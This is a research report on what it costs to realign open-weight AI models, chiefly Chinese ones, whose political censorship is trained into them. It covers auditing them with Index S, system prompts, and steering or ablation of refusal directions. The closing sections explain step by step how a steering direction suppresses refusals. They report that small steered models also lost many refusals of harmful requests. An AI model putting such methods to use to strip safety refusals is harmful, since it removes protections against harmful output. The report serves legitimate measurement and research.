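# The cost of realigning open-weight AI models after release, and who can pay it

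## Open weights, built-in values and the parts of the cost

An open-weight model is an AI language model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what text it produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and change it. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on their owners' servers, and customers can only send them questions. Open-weight families include DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen from China, Meta's Llama and NVIDIA's Nemotron from the United States, and TildeOpen from Latvia. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish the text they used for training.

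Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets the values trained into it. Soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, users found that it refused to answer questions about Chinese politics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found the same behaviour in copies running on private machines, so a filter on the company's website could not fully explain it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes Chinese models as having some political discipline "built into the weights themselves".

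Realignment is the changing of a released model's expressed values by someone other than its developer. The best-known example is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity made from R1. R1 is the base model, meaning the released model from which the new version starts. R1 1776 is a derivative, meaning a published version made from a base model.

### How values get into the weights

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, most of it web pages. In post-training, which is much smaller, it learns how to answer and which requests to decline. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and goes on to preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Both stages shape the model's values, often without anyone having decided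 that they should.

The best evidence on pretraining comes from models whose developers published their data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three such models, including the American OLMo 3, and used two other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, with the widest gap in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. The researchers then tested the models on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice sites, 2,160 times each in varied wordings. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data and in the models' answers correlated at 0.88, and most of the models showed this correlation before any post-training.

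The correlation covers only eight issues and does not establish that the documents caused the opinions. The tilt in the data looks real, though. When Ceron and colleagues checked their classifier on news articles that people had labelled, it missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so its errors probably understate the gap.

Governments write for the web too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all Uyghur web data. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) examined 740,000 Chinese documents from an open pretraining corpus. Among those that mention Taiwan, documents in the Simplified characters of the mainland used Beijing's political vocabulary 3.7 times as often as documents in the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Ko teaches at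 a university and is a member of Taiwan's parliament, so he is a party to the dispute he studies.

That difference may explain an odd result from an American model. Ko asked NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the question was in Simplified characters, compared with 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Besides the web corpus, the post-training data could also be a cause, since NVIDIA says it includes text generated by Chinese models. Either way, a buyer who picks an American model to avoid Beijing's position on Taiwan may still get it, depending on the script of the question.

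Post-training affects a model's values more than the amount of training suggests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers in steps of ten, and trained three small open models on each. When a set leaned towards one group, the resulting model leaned even further towards that group on the questions covered in training. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced answers then brought a Llama model back to the middle, whichever of the eleven versions it started from. Preference training left much more of the old leaning in place. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports a compatible pattern, in which supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and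 the usual preference data mostly reinforces them, because the preferred and rejected answers hardly differ in values.

If the result of Liu and colleagues held for large models and free conversation, anyone able to fine-tune a model could undo its developer's post-training. Multiple-choice survey answers are a narrow test of whether post-training can be undone.

### Values by law and values by choice

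In China, the law governs part of what developers do at both stages. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services for the mainland public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and they prohibit content that incites the overturn of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same article also prohibits promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, so it combines political control with ordinary public protection. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it and fix the problem, for example by training the model further.

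The Measures do not cover research or models that are not offered to the mainland public. As written, then, they do not govern a weights file that a company publishes for programmers abroad. But a company that trains one model for both audiences exports the domestic values with it.

A national standard shows which stages of training the rules apply to. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China and in force since 1 November 2025, requires providers to sample every data source and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Providers must also filter the data they keep. For post-training, the standard suggests fine-tuning on specially annotated safety data. In its tests, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions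 in one bank and at most 5% of those in another, which must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text, says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures.

The second bank matters because it keeps a model from refusing questions about Chinese history. The model must answer them without harming the nation's image, and the easiest way to do both is to give the approved account.

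European developers also select training data by political content. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda. They still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in what remained, so they sorted the Russian text into 200 topic clusters and dropped those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, about 5% of the Russian documents. Because the filter worked by subject, it would have removed Russian criticism of the war along with defences of it. The company chose to do this and published its reasons, which differs from complying with a legal duty backed by penalties, but in both cases someone decides which political writing to exclude from training.

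### Refusal, reframing, stance and missing knowledge

A model's values show in its answers in several ways, and a method that changes one may not change the others. One way is refusing to answer. Ko collected 27 responses from a Qwen model about what happened at Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and 23 were refusals. In English, the model typically wrote "I cannot provide information on this topic."

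The other four answers were reframing, meaning the model answered but gave one side's account or left out key facts. In one, the government "took decisive measures to quell" the turmoil. None of the 27 answers stated that the army fired on civilians.

Stance is the position a model takes when it does answer. Ko measured it by asking for a bare yes or no to opposed statements. In Traditional Chinese, the Qwen model gave "yes" a probability of 0.57 for the statement that the army fired on civilians and 0.58 for its denial, so it effectively took no position. A version that hobbyists had edited to remove refusals was far more likely to say yes to the statement than to the denial.

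Models often reframe an answer instead of refusing to give one, which is harder to notice. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 refused only 2.7% of the roughly 10,000 questions it censored and gave a stock pro-government reply to the rest. According to *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's models seldom refuse outright, but they leave out critical content and add phrases from official outlets. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected, for instance by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of political answers in Chinese but only 2% of those in English.

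Chinese models may be shifting from refusing questions to answering them with the government's narrative. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that take pictures as well as text. Over four generations of Qwen, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% of answers, while answers that advanced the government's narrative rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. The four models differ in size and design, so policy may not be the only cause. Human experts agreed only modestly on what counts as reframing, and the AI judge used to produce these figures missed more than half of the cases that the experts flagged, which suggests that the true rates are higher. When asked in Chinese, a French and an American model also repeated the official narrative in 6.4% of answers, compared with 18.7% for the Chinese models.

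A fourth possibility is that the model cannot answer because the facts were never in its training data, though this may look like a problem of values. Filters like the Chinese and Latvian ones can produce such gaps, as can a language with little independent writing on the web. The cost of a repair depends on whether the model has already learned the facts. Removing refusals from Qwen added no data, so the model had already learned whatever it could then affirm about 1989. If a model never learned the facts, removing refusals cannot recover them, and somebody has to supply text that contains them.

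### The ladder of methods

The methods of realignment form a ladder, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, leaving the weights as they are.
- Steering adds a computed direction to the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while it runs, to shift its behaviour.
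- Ablation, which hobbyists call abliteration, edits the weights so that one internal direction, such as the one linked to refusal, no longer acts.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights, usually made by a method called LoRA, that someone trains on chosen examples and attaches to the unchanged base model.
- Full fine-tuning trains the finished model further on chosen examples and lets all of its weights change.
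- Continued pretraining resumes the first training stage on billions of tokens of new text, usually in the writing of one language or region (a token is the unit of text in which the trade counts and prices data, about three quarters of an English word).
- A new model starts from nothing, which for TildeOpen meant 2 trillion tokens and about 1.5 million processor-hours on a supercomputer.

Supplying missing knowledge mostly requires the last two rungs. A system prompt can state a few missing facts, and fine-tuning examples can add some more, but neither replaces a body of writing that the model wasn't trained on.

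### The parts of the cost

One identity covers every rung:

total = measurement + data + training + staff + (hosting + upkeep) × time

Measurement is the cost of testing the model before and after the change. Data covers writing, buying and checking the examples or texts. Training is the computing needed to make the change, which is zero for a system prompt. Staff means the people who choose the method, decide what the model should say and build the changed model. Hosting is the hardware and electricity needed to run the model, whether a company, a public body or the user runs it. Upkeep covers repairs, repeated tests and moving the change to a newer base model.

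The maker pays the first four terms once for each version, while hosting and upkeep recur for as long as anyone uses it. If a version cost $60,000 to make and $10,000 a month to host and maintain, to use invented figures, then after six months running it would have cost as much as making it. The two kinds of cost overlap somewhat, because the maintainers repeat part of the one-off work as upkeep each time they move to a new base model.

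Hosting varies more than any other recurring cost. Ko ran the 74-billion-parameter Nemotron on one graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation made this possible by storing the weights at lower precision, mostly two bits each, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. At the usual sixteen bits, the weights would fill about 148 gigabytes. The model also has a mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by using only some of the parameters, called active parameters, for any one token (9 billion in this case). By contrast, Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity.

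The choice of method also affects the recurring costs. Several adapters can share one running copy of their base model, whereas a fully fine-tuned version needs its own. Someone who only uploads a derivative for others to download pays nothing for hosting, because each user pays to run it. So someone who can afford to change a model often can't afford to offer it to a million people. If the one-off costs are small, something else must keep realigned versions from spreading.

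## Measuring a model's values before and after a change

Anyone who realigns a model has to measure its values twice, first to learn what needs changing and then to learn whether the change worked and what else it altered. The second measurement uses the same questions, so most of the work comes at the start. Ko's study of models' answers about Taiwan is a good guide to the steps because he put the same questions to two original models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and to an ablated version of each.

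### Choosing the questions

Ko used 22 pairs of opposed statements. In the 16 pairs about sovereignty, one statement fits the position of Taiwan's government, which calls its state the Republic of China (ROC), and the other fits that of the People's Republic of China (PRC). Three more concern 1989: whether the army fired on civilians, whether the death toll was far above the official 241, and whether the movement was peaceful or a "counter-revolutionary riot".

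The last three pairs are controls that copy the form of the sovereignty statements but concern Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. If a model did badly on the controls in one script, it would be weak in that script, and we could infer little about its politics from its answers about Taiwan in the same script.

This list suits Taiwan, but in Uganda it would have missed an important problem. The China Media Project tested a local-language chatbot that its makers had fine-tuned from Qwen-3. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, the chatbot echoed Beijing's narratives about China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Questions about Tiananmen would not have revealed the softened criticism. A tester should therefore start from the subjects on which the model's future users could be misled, including their own country's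 politics.

It also helps to list the facts that a full answer to each question must contain. Without such a list, a judge can catch a false statement but will easily miss an omission. Yang and colleagues made these lists for the 200 images they showed to Chinese and other models.

### Languages, scripts and settings

Ko asked every question in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English. He produced the Simplified version with a program that converts the characters but not the vocabulary, so any difference in answers between the two Chinese versions comes from the script.

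Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, used these three languages and added Russian and Spanish. Working for the testing company Vals AI, he asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions about China. Most of the models, including American ones, answered more favourably to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger in the Chinese models.

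Ozerov varied the setting too. When a system prompt told a model it was working inside an American company, its answers were generally less pro-Beijing. Chinese models running as coding agents typically refused less and endorsed official positions less often than they did as plain chatbots. A result from a plain chatbot may therefore not hold for the product people use. It is safest to test the product itself, with its own system prompt and tools and at the precision its users will run, since quantisation can bring back censorship that fine-tuning had removed.

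### Forced choices and Index S

Ko showed the models each statement in three phrasings and asked for a bare yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to each candidate word before it writes one, and the software that ran Bolt reports the probabilities of the most likely words. Ko added up the probabilities of words that begin a yes and of words that begin a no, then took the yes share of the total as P(yes). The software that ran Qwen does not report probabilities, so he sampled 20 answers to each prompt and counted the yeses and noes. He could try both methods on Bolt, and they agreed on which side of 0.5 each of the 396 prompts fell.

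He then combined the probabilities into a measure called Index S, which he took from earlier work by Hsiao:

d = P(yes to the ROC statement) − P(yes to the PRC statement)

Index S = the mean of d over all pairs

A score of +1 means the model always affirms Taipei's side and rejects Beijing's, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means it favors neither side.

In Traditional Chinese, the original Bolt gave "yes" a probability of 0.12 for "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China" and 0.06 for the opposite statement, so d is 0.12 − 0.06 = +0.06. The value of d was +0.75 for the pair on whether the PRC has jurisdiction over Taiwan, and +0.68 for the pair on whether the ROC is a sovereign state or ceased to exist in 1949. If these were the only pairs, Index S would be (0.06 + 0.75 + 0.68) ÷ 3, or about +0.50. Over all sixteen sovereignty pairs, it was +0.58.

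The subtraction guards against a mistake Ko made in his pilot, where he asked each question only once. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the PRC, the original Bolt answered no and the ablated Bolt answered yes, so Ko guessed that refusal training had been masking a pro-Beijing model. The full run showed that the probability of yes had risen from 0.42 to 0.60, just enough to change a single answer. But the probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country had also risen, from 0.22 to 0.51. The ablated model was saying yes more often to both claims, and a single question cannot distinguish that from a change of opinion.

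### What the scores showed

These are the scores on the sixteen sovereignty pairs:

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, ablated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, ablated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, ablated, with system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

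The original Bolt sided with Taipei in Traditional Chinese and English but was nearly neutral in Simplified Chinese. Every model scored at least +0.92 on the controls in every script, so weak ability in Simplified Chinese does not explain the drop. Ablation changed Bolt's scores by at most 0.06.

Ablation changed Qwen more, raising its scores by 0.21 to 0.34. On the three 1989 pairs, the scores rose from about zero to between +0.42 and +0.67. The ablated Qwen still affirmed Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. Ko concludes that script matters far more than ablation in both models, but his figures support this only for Bolt. In Qwen, the gap between the scripts is about 0.3, roughly the size of ablation's effect.

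A four-sentence system prompt raised the ablated Qwen's sovereignty scores much more than ablation had, to at least +0.93 in every script. The prompt stated that the model was assisting a user in Taiwan and that the ROC (Taiwan) is a sovereign state outside PRC jurisdiction. It allowed the model to explain Beijing's claims but not to state them as fact, and it specified which language to answer in. Because the prompt largely supplies the answers to the sovereignty questions, this result mainly measures how readily the model follows instructions. Ko expects a prompt with the opposite content would work as well, though he did not try one. More surprisingly, the 1989 scores also rose, to between +0.82 and +0.90, although the prompt does not mention 1989.

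The script may matter so much because models treat it as a clue to where a sentence comes from. Ko's survey of Chinese web pages suggests this explanation, which is plausible but untested. In pages about Taiwan, the survey found mainland political vocabulary far more common in Simplified text than in Traditional. Mainland websites don't fully explain the difference. Among pages with the same kind of web address, such as .cn or .tw, the odds of finding Beijing's terms were still 3.6 times as high in Simplified text. However, more than four in five of the pages about Taiwan contained none of the political terms he searched for, and the corpus is not known to be the training data of either model.

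The study has only sixteen sovereignty pairs, so the 95% interval around Bolt's +0.05 is wide, running from −0.22 to +0.31. Ko tested only two-bit versions of the models, with their reasoning mode off. The maker of the edited Bolt says the edit only partly removed the refusal direction from some of the weights, and the original Bolt had refused just once in 243 open answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a complete ablation would do to that model. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator, and the scoring gives +1 to his own side. He published the items, code and raw answers, so others can check how much that matters.

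Forced choices may also exaggerate how much script affects a model's answers. Ozerov found only a small but consistent difference between Simplified and Traditional Chinese in open answers, and a much larger one in multiple-choice questions. When he required yes-or-no answers, his results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which answer was expected.

### Open answers and their judges

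Forced-choice questions need open-ended ones beside them, because a yes or no can't capture some of what a model says in an open answer. Ko collected 972 open answers. When he asked Bolt in Chinese whether it supported Taiwan's independence, it usually replied only that it was a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. The ablated Qwen no longer refused to discuss the events of 1989, but it used Beijing's names for them, such as "political turmoil", without attributing them. Bolt also used such names, but attributed them to the Chinese government.

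This part of the audit should also include ordinary tasks. Ozerov gave models work that touched on politics only in passing, and some, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official PRC terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. Someone who never asks a political question could still pass these terms on in a document or a picture.

Scoring thousands of open-ended answers is the hard part. A program that searches for phrases like "I cannot discuss" finds refusals easily but misses all reframing. Yang and colleagues therefore scored refusal and official framing separately, which let them see refusal fall and official framing rise over four generations of Qwen. They collected 21,708 answers from nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, and the effect appeared within every model. Official framing was most common,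 at 36.5% of answers, when the researchers showed no picture and asked the model to introduce a person or event by name. With famous political images, it persisted even when they reduced the picture to a silhouette.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every answer. Three human experts also labeled a sample of 200 answers, and 89.2% of the judges' labels matched the experts' majority view. Because most answers contain no reframing, a judge could reach that score and still miss most of the reframed ones. The Chinese models reframed 1.6 times as often as the others according to one judge, and 3.2 times as often according to the other.

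Both judges agreed on the direction, so a model judge is probably good enough to show that a new version reframes less than an old one. This assumes that the judge misses the same share of cases in both versions, which may not hold if the realigned model writes in a different style. People need to check a sample from each version without knowing which version wrote each answer. Ko prepared sheets for a blind check of 324 answers, but nobody has coded them yet.

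Who runs the test also matters, because a company promoting a repaired model has an interest in the original scoring badly. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two companies, Interpretic AI and Hirundo, that published unflattering measurements of Qwen models in October 2026. Both also released modified versions of the models. The measurements may well be right, but by 1 November nobody outside the companies had replicated either result.

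### Testing the changed model

After the change, the tester repeats all of this and looks for two problems. The first is that the old values remain. In *Guided Intelligence*, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing than the original, but could still show its lean. Testers should therefore ask a realigned model questions that its makers did not use in training, and test it in languages they did not train on.

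The other problem is that changing a model's political answers can also make it worse at mathematics or coding, which political questions would not reveal. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a set of tests that a realigner could imitate on a smaller scale. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates AI models for the US government. It downloaded the Chinese model's weights, ran them on its own servers, and first reproduced the developer's published scores on two public tests to check its set-up. A realigner would catch any serious loss of ability by running the same two or three ability tests on the original and changed versions.

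Safety needs its own comparison, because a method that removes political refusals may remove other refusals too. Ko warns that ablated models answer harmful requests, though he did not give them any. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the agent tasks involving such problems. A test with questions alone would have made the model look safer than it was. The tester should give both versions the same harmful requests, as questions and as agent tasks, and count how many each refuses.

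Light edits can also be checked cheaply by comparing the model's weights before and after. Ko compared the files piece by piece and found that ablation had changed 100 of Bolt's 843 blocks of weights, all of the types its maker had declared. This check shows where an edit could have acted but not what it did, since someone could fine-tune the same blocks and still pass.

### CAISI's tests of political narratives

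For a while, the US government did part of this work for free. In September 2025 NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models had. In December 2025 CAISI published similar results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI measured the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, as high as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but only 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. An audit in English alone would therefore have found little wrong with the model. The evaluators had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

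CAISI's reports largely stopped covering political narratives in 2026. The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covered the model's abilities and prices but gave no scores for political narratives, and neither did the July assessment of GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also from July, covered only cyber capabilities.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study how far Chinese models follow the party's talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which allows it to publish nothing. Testers who want figures for a recent model have to produce their own or rely on private companies such as Vals AI.

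### Who decides what is neutral

To compute Index S, somebody must first decide which statement in each pair scores +1. CAISI counts agreement with one party's talking points. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, takes the government's side on how things ought to be, or describes the government favourably "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". Under that rule, an answer can count as leaning towards China for agreeing with an official position that is true. The German company Aleph Alpha assessed balance instead. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), it tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics and judged between 17% and 41% of their answers balanced. But a balanced answer can be wrong, as it would be on whether soldiers shot civilians in 1989.

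Even the names used for Taiwan and the PRC affect the result. Ko took most of his statements from earlier tests, which use "Taiwan" and sometimes use "China" for the PRC. When he reran the sovereignty pairs with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and the PRC's full name, every model's score rose in every script, by 0.10 to 0.33. In Simplified Chinese, the original Bolt's score rose from +0.05, which is not statistically different from zero, to a statistically significant +0.24.

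Every version of Bolt scored higher than every version of Qwen under both wordings, so Ko concludes that the wording affects the level of the scores but not the ranking. Comparisons before and after a change are less reliable. With the old wording, ablation raised Qwen's score in Simplified Chinese by 0.21, from −0.36 to −0.15. With the new wording, it raised the score by 0.37, from −0.19 to +0.18. Someone deciding whether ablation is worth the trouble could get either figure, depending on which term the questions use for the state.

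Scoring rules can also be biased, sometimes by accident. The Taiwan Sovereignty Benchmark, from which many of Ko's items derive, fails any answer that contains certain phrases unless the answer clearly attributes them to Beijing. Ko applied its rules, and those of his own earlier benchmark, to his open answers and read every failure. The rules worked well on the original Qwen, where 206 of 211 failed answers asserted Beijing's position. But 64 of the original Bolt's 89 failed answers did not. Most of those 64 either attributed the claim to Beijing in words that the list of exceptions didn't cover or denied it. Across all the models, sixteen answers failed only because of sentences such as "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China", where the denial contains the forbidden phrase.

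Ko proposes the ROC Constitution as the reference for factual questions because every president since 1996, from both major parties, has taken office under it. He accepts that it is not neutral either. It seems a defensible choice for a model that will serve people in Taiwan, but Beijing would reject it. Some of the expressions he wants testers to stop treating as suspect, such as "one China, respective interpretations", come from governments of one Taiwanese party, the Kuomintang.

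Testers can reduce their dependence on any reference in several ways. They can separate factual questions, such as whether the army fired on civilians, from questions of preference, such as whether Taiwan should unify with the mainland, and should not combine the two in a single score. Ko recommends this separation but admits that his own index does not follow it. Testers can also check whether a model attributes each side's claims instead of stating them as fact, which doesn't require deciding who is right.

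Consistency may be the most useful measure because it does not require a neutral point. If a model affirms a sentence in one script and rejects the same sentence in another, at least one answer is wrong by any standard. The gap of 0.53 between Bolt's scores in the two Chinese scripts is therefore a defect, whatever one thinks about Taiwan. But consistency is not enough by itself, since a model that repeated one government's line in every language would pass.

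Anyone who changes a model's values must still choose a target. The honest course is to state the target, publish the questions and raw answers, and let people with other views rescore the answers. Fairness also requires asking the same kinds of question about other governments. CAISI's narrative test and Ozerov's study both tested American models with questions about China, so neither measures how closely an American model follows the US government's account of its own actions.

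### What an audit costs

Suppose a tester writes 300 questions, asks each in five languages or scripts, and collects three answers to each version from the original model and three from the changed one, for a total of 9,000 answers. The estimates below use the token prices that CAISI listed in May 2026 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is used to price the answers, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model used to price the judges. The hours are assumptions.

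| Item | Assumption | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing questions and required facts | 15 minutes for each of 300 | 75 hours |
| Translating into four more languages or scripts | 5 minutes for each of 1,200 | 100 hours |
| Checking the model judges | 3 people, 200 answers each, 5 minutes per answer | 50 hours |
| Running and analysing the tests | two weeks for one engineer | 80 hours |
| Generating the answers | 100 tokens in and 700 out for each | about $23 |
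| Two model judges | 2,200 tokens in and 200 out for each verdict | about $46 |

At an assumed $60 an hour, the 305 hours of work cost $18,300. Computing costs about $70 more, and would stay under $700 even if the judges cost ten times as much and the models wrote ten times as many tokens because their reasoning was switched on. Ability and safety tests would add to the total. Hosting would too, because nobody sells access to a newly changed model by the token. Hosting a small or heavily compressed model can cost almost nothing, since one consumer graphics card was enough for all four of Ko's models. Hosting a very large one on eight rented data-centre processors, at an assumed $4 an hour each, would cost $320 for a ten-hour day.

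Testers should therefore try to save labour, and AI can already do some of it. An AI agent wrote the code for Ko's study, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and further copies of the agent recomputed every number from the raw data. Ko designed the study, decided on each experiment and reviewed the results. If AI also did the translation and analysis in the larger audit, people would still need about 125 hours to write the questions and check the judges, which would cost $7,500.

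A repeat audit is cheaper because the questions and their translations already exist. If checking the judges takes 50 hours and running the tests takes perhaps 20, it would cost about $4,200.

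## Changing a model without training it: system prompts, steering and ablation

System prompts, steering and ablation don't train the model on new text. They often cost less than the audits done before and after them.

### System prompts

A system prompt needs no special hardware and no access to the model's internals, and the operator can correct a mistake in minutes.

The four-sentence prompt that moved an ablated Qwen close to Taipei's position in all three scripts is the best evidence that a prompt can change a model's stance. With it, the model's average probability of agreeing with Beijing's statements was at most 0.04. Ko concludes that a model's leaning is a default that a few sentences can override, at least in yes-or-no answers. But he gave the prompt only to a version that no longer refused questions, so we don't know whether it would get the original Qwen to discuss 1989. *Multilingual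 Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025) mentions a 2023 test on American survey questions in which prompting models to express particular viewpoints did not work. Models then followed instructions much less well, which may explain the difference.

A prompt costs a little each time the model processes it. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, a 200-token prompt sent with a million messages costs $200. If the operator adds facts and the prompt grows to 5,000 tokens, the cost rises to $5,000, and every conversation has 5,000 fewer tokens of room for the user's text. Hosts can reduce the expense by processing the prompt once and reusing the result, but the prompt still takes up the same room.

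The larger limitation is that a prompt works only where its author controls the deployment. A ministry can rely on one in a chatbot it runs for citizens, but anyone who downloads a derivative model can delete its prompt or replace it with opposite instructions.

### How steering works

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Prompts the model is about to refuse tend to produce different lists from prompts it is about to answer, and steering uses that difference.

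To find it, researchers run the model on a set of prompts that it refuses and a set that it answers, and average the activations of each set. Subtracting the second average from the first gives an arrow that points from answering towards refusing. They shorten or lengthen the arrow to length 1 and call it v. While the model writes, the software changes the activation at every token:

h' = h + a·s·v

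Here h is the layer's output activation and h' is the activation the next layer receives. The factor s scales the push to match the size of the activations in that layer. The operator chooses a, the strength of the push, which moves the model towards refusing if a is positive and away from it if a is negative.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. Two refused prompts give the activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two answered prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A new question has h = (5, 5), close to the refused prompts. With s = 8 and a = −0.5, the push is −4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, −3.2), so h' = (2.6, 1.8). That is close to the average of the answered prompts, so the later layers process the question as if it were an ordinary one.

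The push takes almost no computing or memory, and the operator can switch it off at any time because the weights don't change. But the operator must be able to alter the activations of the running model. A customer who buys answers from a host can't do this unless the host offers it, and users of a published derivative would need software that applies the push.

### Removing political refusals

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, ran the most detailed test of steering on political refusals. They work for Multiverse Computing, which sells modified models, so they have an interest in the method's success. They published their evaluation code.

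To catch propaganda as well as plain refusals, they collected five answers to each prompt and had a second language model label each answer +1 for a refusal or −1 for a genuine reply. That model's instructions describe twelve kinds of refusal, including propaganda, reframing, pretended ignorance and gibberish. The prompt's score is the average of the labels, with more weight on the answers that Qwen was more likely to give. If four of five equally likely answers were refusals, the score would be (4 − 1) ÷ 5 = +0.6. Any prompt with a score above zero counts as refused.

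In their best version, they computed the direction from 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 ordinary ones, which included programming, mathematics and everyday conversation. This version gives more weight to prompts with clear scores and less to directions in which ordinary prompts vary a lot anyway. They then tested the steered models on 340 other questions about Chinese politics, on 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse, and on standard tests of ability:

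| Test | 80B reasoning model | 4B reasoning model | 4B standard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political questions refused | 92.4% → 23.8% | 81.5% → 34.7% | 89.1% → 32.7% |
| Harmful requests refused | 99% → 99% | 98% → 78% | 99% → 55% |
| School mathematics | 96.7% → 96.1% | 95.0% → 95.1% | 93.4% → 93.6% |
| Programming | 95.7% → 93.9% | 87.2% → 86.6% | 73.8% → 73.2% |
| Engineering questions | 76.9% → 67.7% | 66.8% → 66.2% | 61.6% → 61.2% |
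| Philosophy questions | 73.0% → 69.5% | 55.3% → 57.1% | 58.7% → 59.3% |

The large model lost most of its political refusals but none of its safety refusals, while the small models lost many of both. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models store all refusals in much the same way, so suppressing one kind also weakens the others.

The result for the large model is less secure than it looks in the table. The researchers tried eight combinations of formula and prompt set on it, and the other seven only lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests to between 81% and 92%. They chose the best combination using the same test scores they report, so part of its advantage could be luck. The steered model also scored nine points lower on engineering questions, which matters to anyone who uses it for technical work. The researchers had set 30–40% as a reasonable refusal rate for the political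 questions, because some of them ask for things like incitement to insurrection. The steered model refused 23.8%, so it answered more of the political questions than they had aimed for.

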